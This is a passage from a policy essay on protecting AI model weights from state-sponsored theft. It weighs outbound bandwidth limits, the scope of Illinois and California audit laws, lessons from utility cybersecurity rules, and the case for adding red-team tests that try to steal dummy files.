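The speed limit in the SL5 draft relies on this size. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to copy them is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

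| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | About 5 years |

Even with a limit of 1 megabit per second, the attackers at Littleton would have had time to copy this model before the FBI called. To prevent a full copy over the five years that Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks, the limit would have to be about 0.1 megabits per second. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only a quarter of the time.

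A limit of 0.1 megabits per second would be difficult for a public product. At about six bytes per word, it allows about 2,000 words a second, enough to serve 40 people at once if each answer appears at 50 words a second. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to normal use. Such limits would suit a model used only for research inside the company much better than a popular chatbot.

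Even so, the speed limit on the outgoing connection is the best reason to think audits could do more for AI developers than they have for utilities. The CIP rules that would have worked in 2017 acted at a network's border and did not depend on recognising the intruder. The speed limit likewise slows a thief with a valid password as much as one without, and an auditor can measure it.

Large developers are also much richer than Littleton, which relied on a contractor to patch its firewall, but their attackers will spend more on each target. Developers may also have too little incentive to invest in security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company that pays. Utilities had a similar problem with reliability, and most of the rules they follow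 exist because Congress stopped leaving reliability to them.

Concentrating model weights in a secure enclave also has limits. RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model, from training to running it on a customer's premises. The FAR.AI speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although developers were moving away from this. An attacker who found one forgotten copy would not need to breach the enclave, however secure it was.

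A thief may not need the weights. RAND warns in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that some of the techniques and know-how that make a model better can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. One company's human resources page leaked information in a similar way, through a photograph that showed its control equipment in the background. According to RAND, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a company can't lock it in one place. It is more like the network diagrams on utilities' office servers than like weights, and the Illinois act's security clause does not cover it.

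### Four predictions

These similarities and differences lead to four predictions about state hackers and audited AI developers. Events could refute each of them.

State hackers will usually get into AI developers through a supplier or an ordinary office system. The Russians reached utilities through an excavating company and a professional-services firm, and AI developers also depend on outside firms, such as data centres and software makers. In a similar example RAND gives from another industry, attackers reached the password company LastPass through an employee's home computer, using a flaw in a media program for which a patch had been available for more than two years. An auditor checking the machines that store model weights would not look at an employee's home computer. This prediction would be wrong if five or more of the first ten well-documented state intrusions at large developers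 began on a system covered by the audited framework or with a dishonest employee. Intrusions that begin with a dishonest employee are a real possibility, because RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Developers and auditors will disagree about scope, most likely over the word "unreleased," which the Illinois General Assembly used in its act but did not define. It could describe weights that the developer has not published. But the act also requires developers to state each model's "release date" when they make it available, and in that sense a model behind a public chatbot has been released even though its weights are secret. Under the second reading, a developer could leave its most widely used model out of the security part of its framework. It would probably protect those weights anyway, for commercial reasons, but an auditor could not report a weakness there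 as a violation. Utilities responded to a similar boundary by dividing plant networks so that each part fell below the medium-impact threshold. The prediction will be wrong if the audit reports published in 2028 and 2029 all cover deployed models, backup copies and suppliers' access, and no developer objects.

New rules will arrive after the attack methods they are meant to stop. For utilities, the supplier rules took more than six years and the monitoring rules more than seven. The case for expecting the same delay in AI is weaker, because the Illinois act does not prescribe measures that lawmakers would have to update. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer could therefore respond to a new attack within weeks, but if it chose not to, nobody could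 make it act until the law changed. This prediction is wrong if most large developers add an auditable defence to their frameworks within a year after each major new attack method is disclosed.

Outsiders will discover many of the intrusions, and auditors will discover hardly any. The FBI told Littleton about its intruders, and federal investigators told other companies about the Russians. Large developers have much better security teams than Littleton and should find more intruders themselves, so the prediction about outsiders is less certain. The prediction about auditors is safer because an annual compliance check is not a search for intruders. It would be wrong if auditors were the first to find several state intrusions, and the prediction about outsiders would be wrong if developers' own staff found most of them first.

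The last of these tests needs information that the public may never get. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. Illinois will publish an annual summary of serious incidents from January 2029, but it may leave out thefts that have injured nobody. Requiring developers to report confidentially every theft of model weights, and who found it, would provide much of the missing information.

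There are also too few large developers for the statistical comparison that might be possible with utilities. That comparison needed more than a thousand companies, and perhaps a dozen developers will come under the Illinois act. If a developer passes its audit and then has its weights stolen, the theft will show that passing was not enough to prevent it, but not whether the audit reduced the risk.

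### Whether to drop, widen or supplement the audits

The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an early version of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She said a register without such standards would "breed distrust". Robert Lee made a related argument about utilities when he asked for a pause in new CIP rules. RAND also warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

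Audits also create a new target for foreign intelligence services, because auditors under the Illinois act are allowed to read unredacted documents about a developer's defences. In 2012, the group behind Havex stole logins from the nuclear consultancy, which was in a similar position. The Illinois act lets developers reduce this risk by keeping the documents on their premises and restricting note-taking. Under SB 813, California's agency must treat an auditor's own "lapses in cybersecurity" as a possible reason to withdraw the auditor's recognition.

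*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes the senator's argument that California had to act because Washington would not. At the same hearing as Bennett, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to financial ones and said that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison is limited, because an accountant doesn't have to consider a foreign agency that studies the accounts to get round them. But the utility cases give some support for keeping audits, since auditors at many companies found problems with remote access, the Russians' main way in.

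Dropping the audits would remove the pressure to fix such problems without replacing it. Legislators could instead widen the audits to address the gaps in scope, by deleting the word "unreleased" and adding suppliers and office systems that lead to the weights. They could also require each developer to name the RAND level it claims. This would be the easiest of these changes and probably the most useful, because the public could then see whether a clean audit concerns defenses against criminals or against foreign states.

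A wider audit would still have the drawbacks of auditing. RAND's experts could not agree on what SL4 and SL5 require, so a legislature that wrote a detailed list of requirements today might make developers spend heavily on the wrong measures. Utilities also spent a lot of time collecting evidence for their auditors, and companies have to collect more evidence when the rules cover more systems.

Adversarial testing addresses Senator King's question to NERC about whether anyone attacks these companies to see if they are safe. RAND recommends basic testing of this kind from SL2 and more rigorous tests at each higher level. From SL3 it adds frequent threat hunting, which means searching for intruders who are already inside. At SL4, RAND also wants testers to try to steal the weights. A developer could place a dummy file of the same size next to the real weights for testers to steal instead, and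 the testers would record how much of it they got out and how long it took anyone to notice.

These tests also have weaknesses. A hired team has weeks and must work within a contract, while a state has years and can bribe or threaten employees, so a team's failure to get in is weaker evidence than its success. The testers also learn exactly how to rob the company, so they need at least as much vetting as the auditors. Threat hunting produces false alarms, and Volt Typhoon's use of ordinary tools shows how much even a skilled hunter can miss.

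Private testing won't be enough for SL5, the highest level. *AI Security Priorities* argues that only the government has the powers and capabilities SL5 requires, and Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. The utility cases support part of this argument, because the government knew about the intruders at Littleton before the utility did. They also show the risk of relying on the government, since the attackers had been there for more than eight months by then.

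The best option is to keep the audits and add both kinds of testing. Illinois developers could begin without a new law. Their frameworks must already describe how they use third parties to assess whether their protections work, so a developer could promise an annual test in which someone tries to steal a dummy file, and the auditor would have to report if the developer skipped the test. The CIP standards require a vulnerability assessment, but auditors confirm only that it took place and that the utility followed up. An AI auditor should also report whether the testers got the file out.
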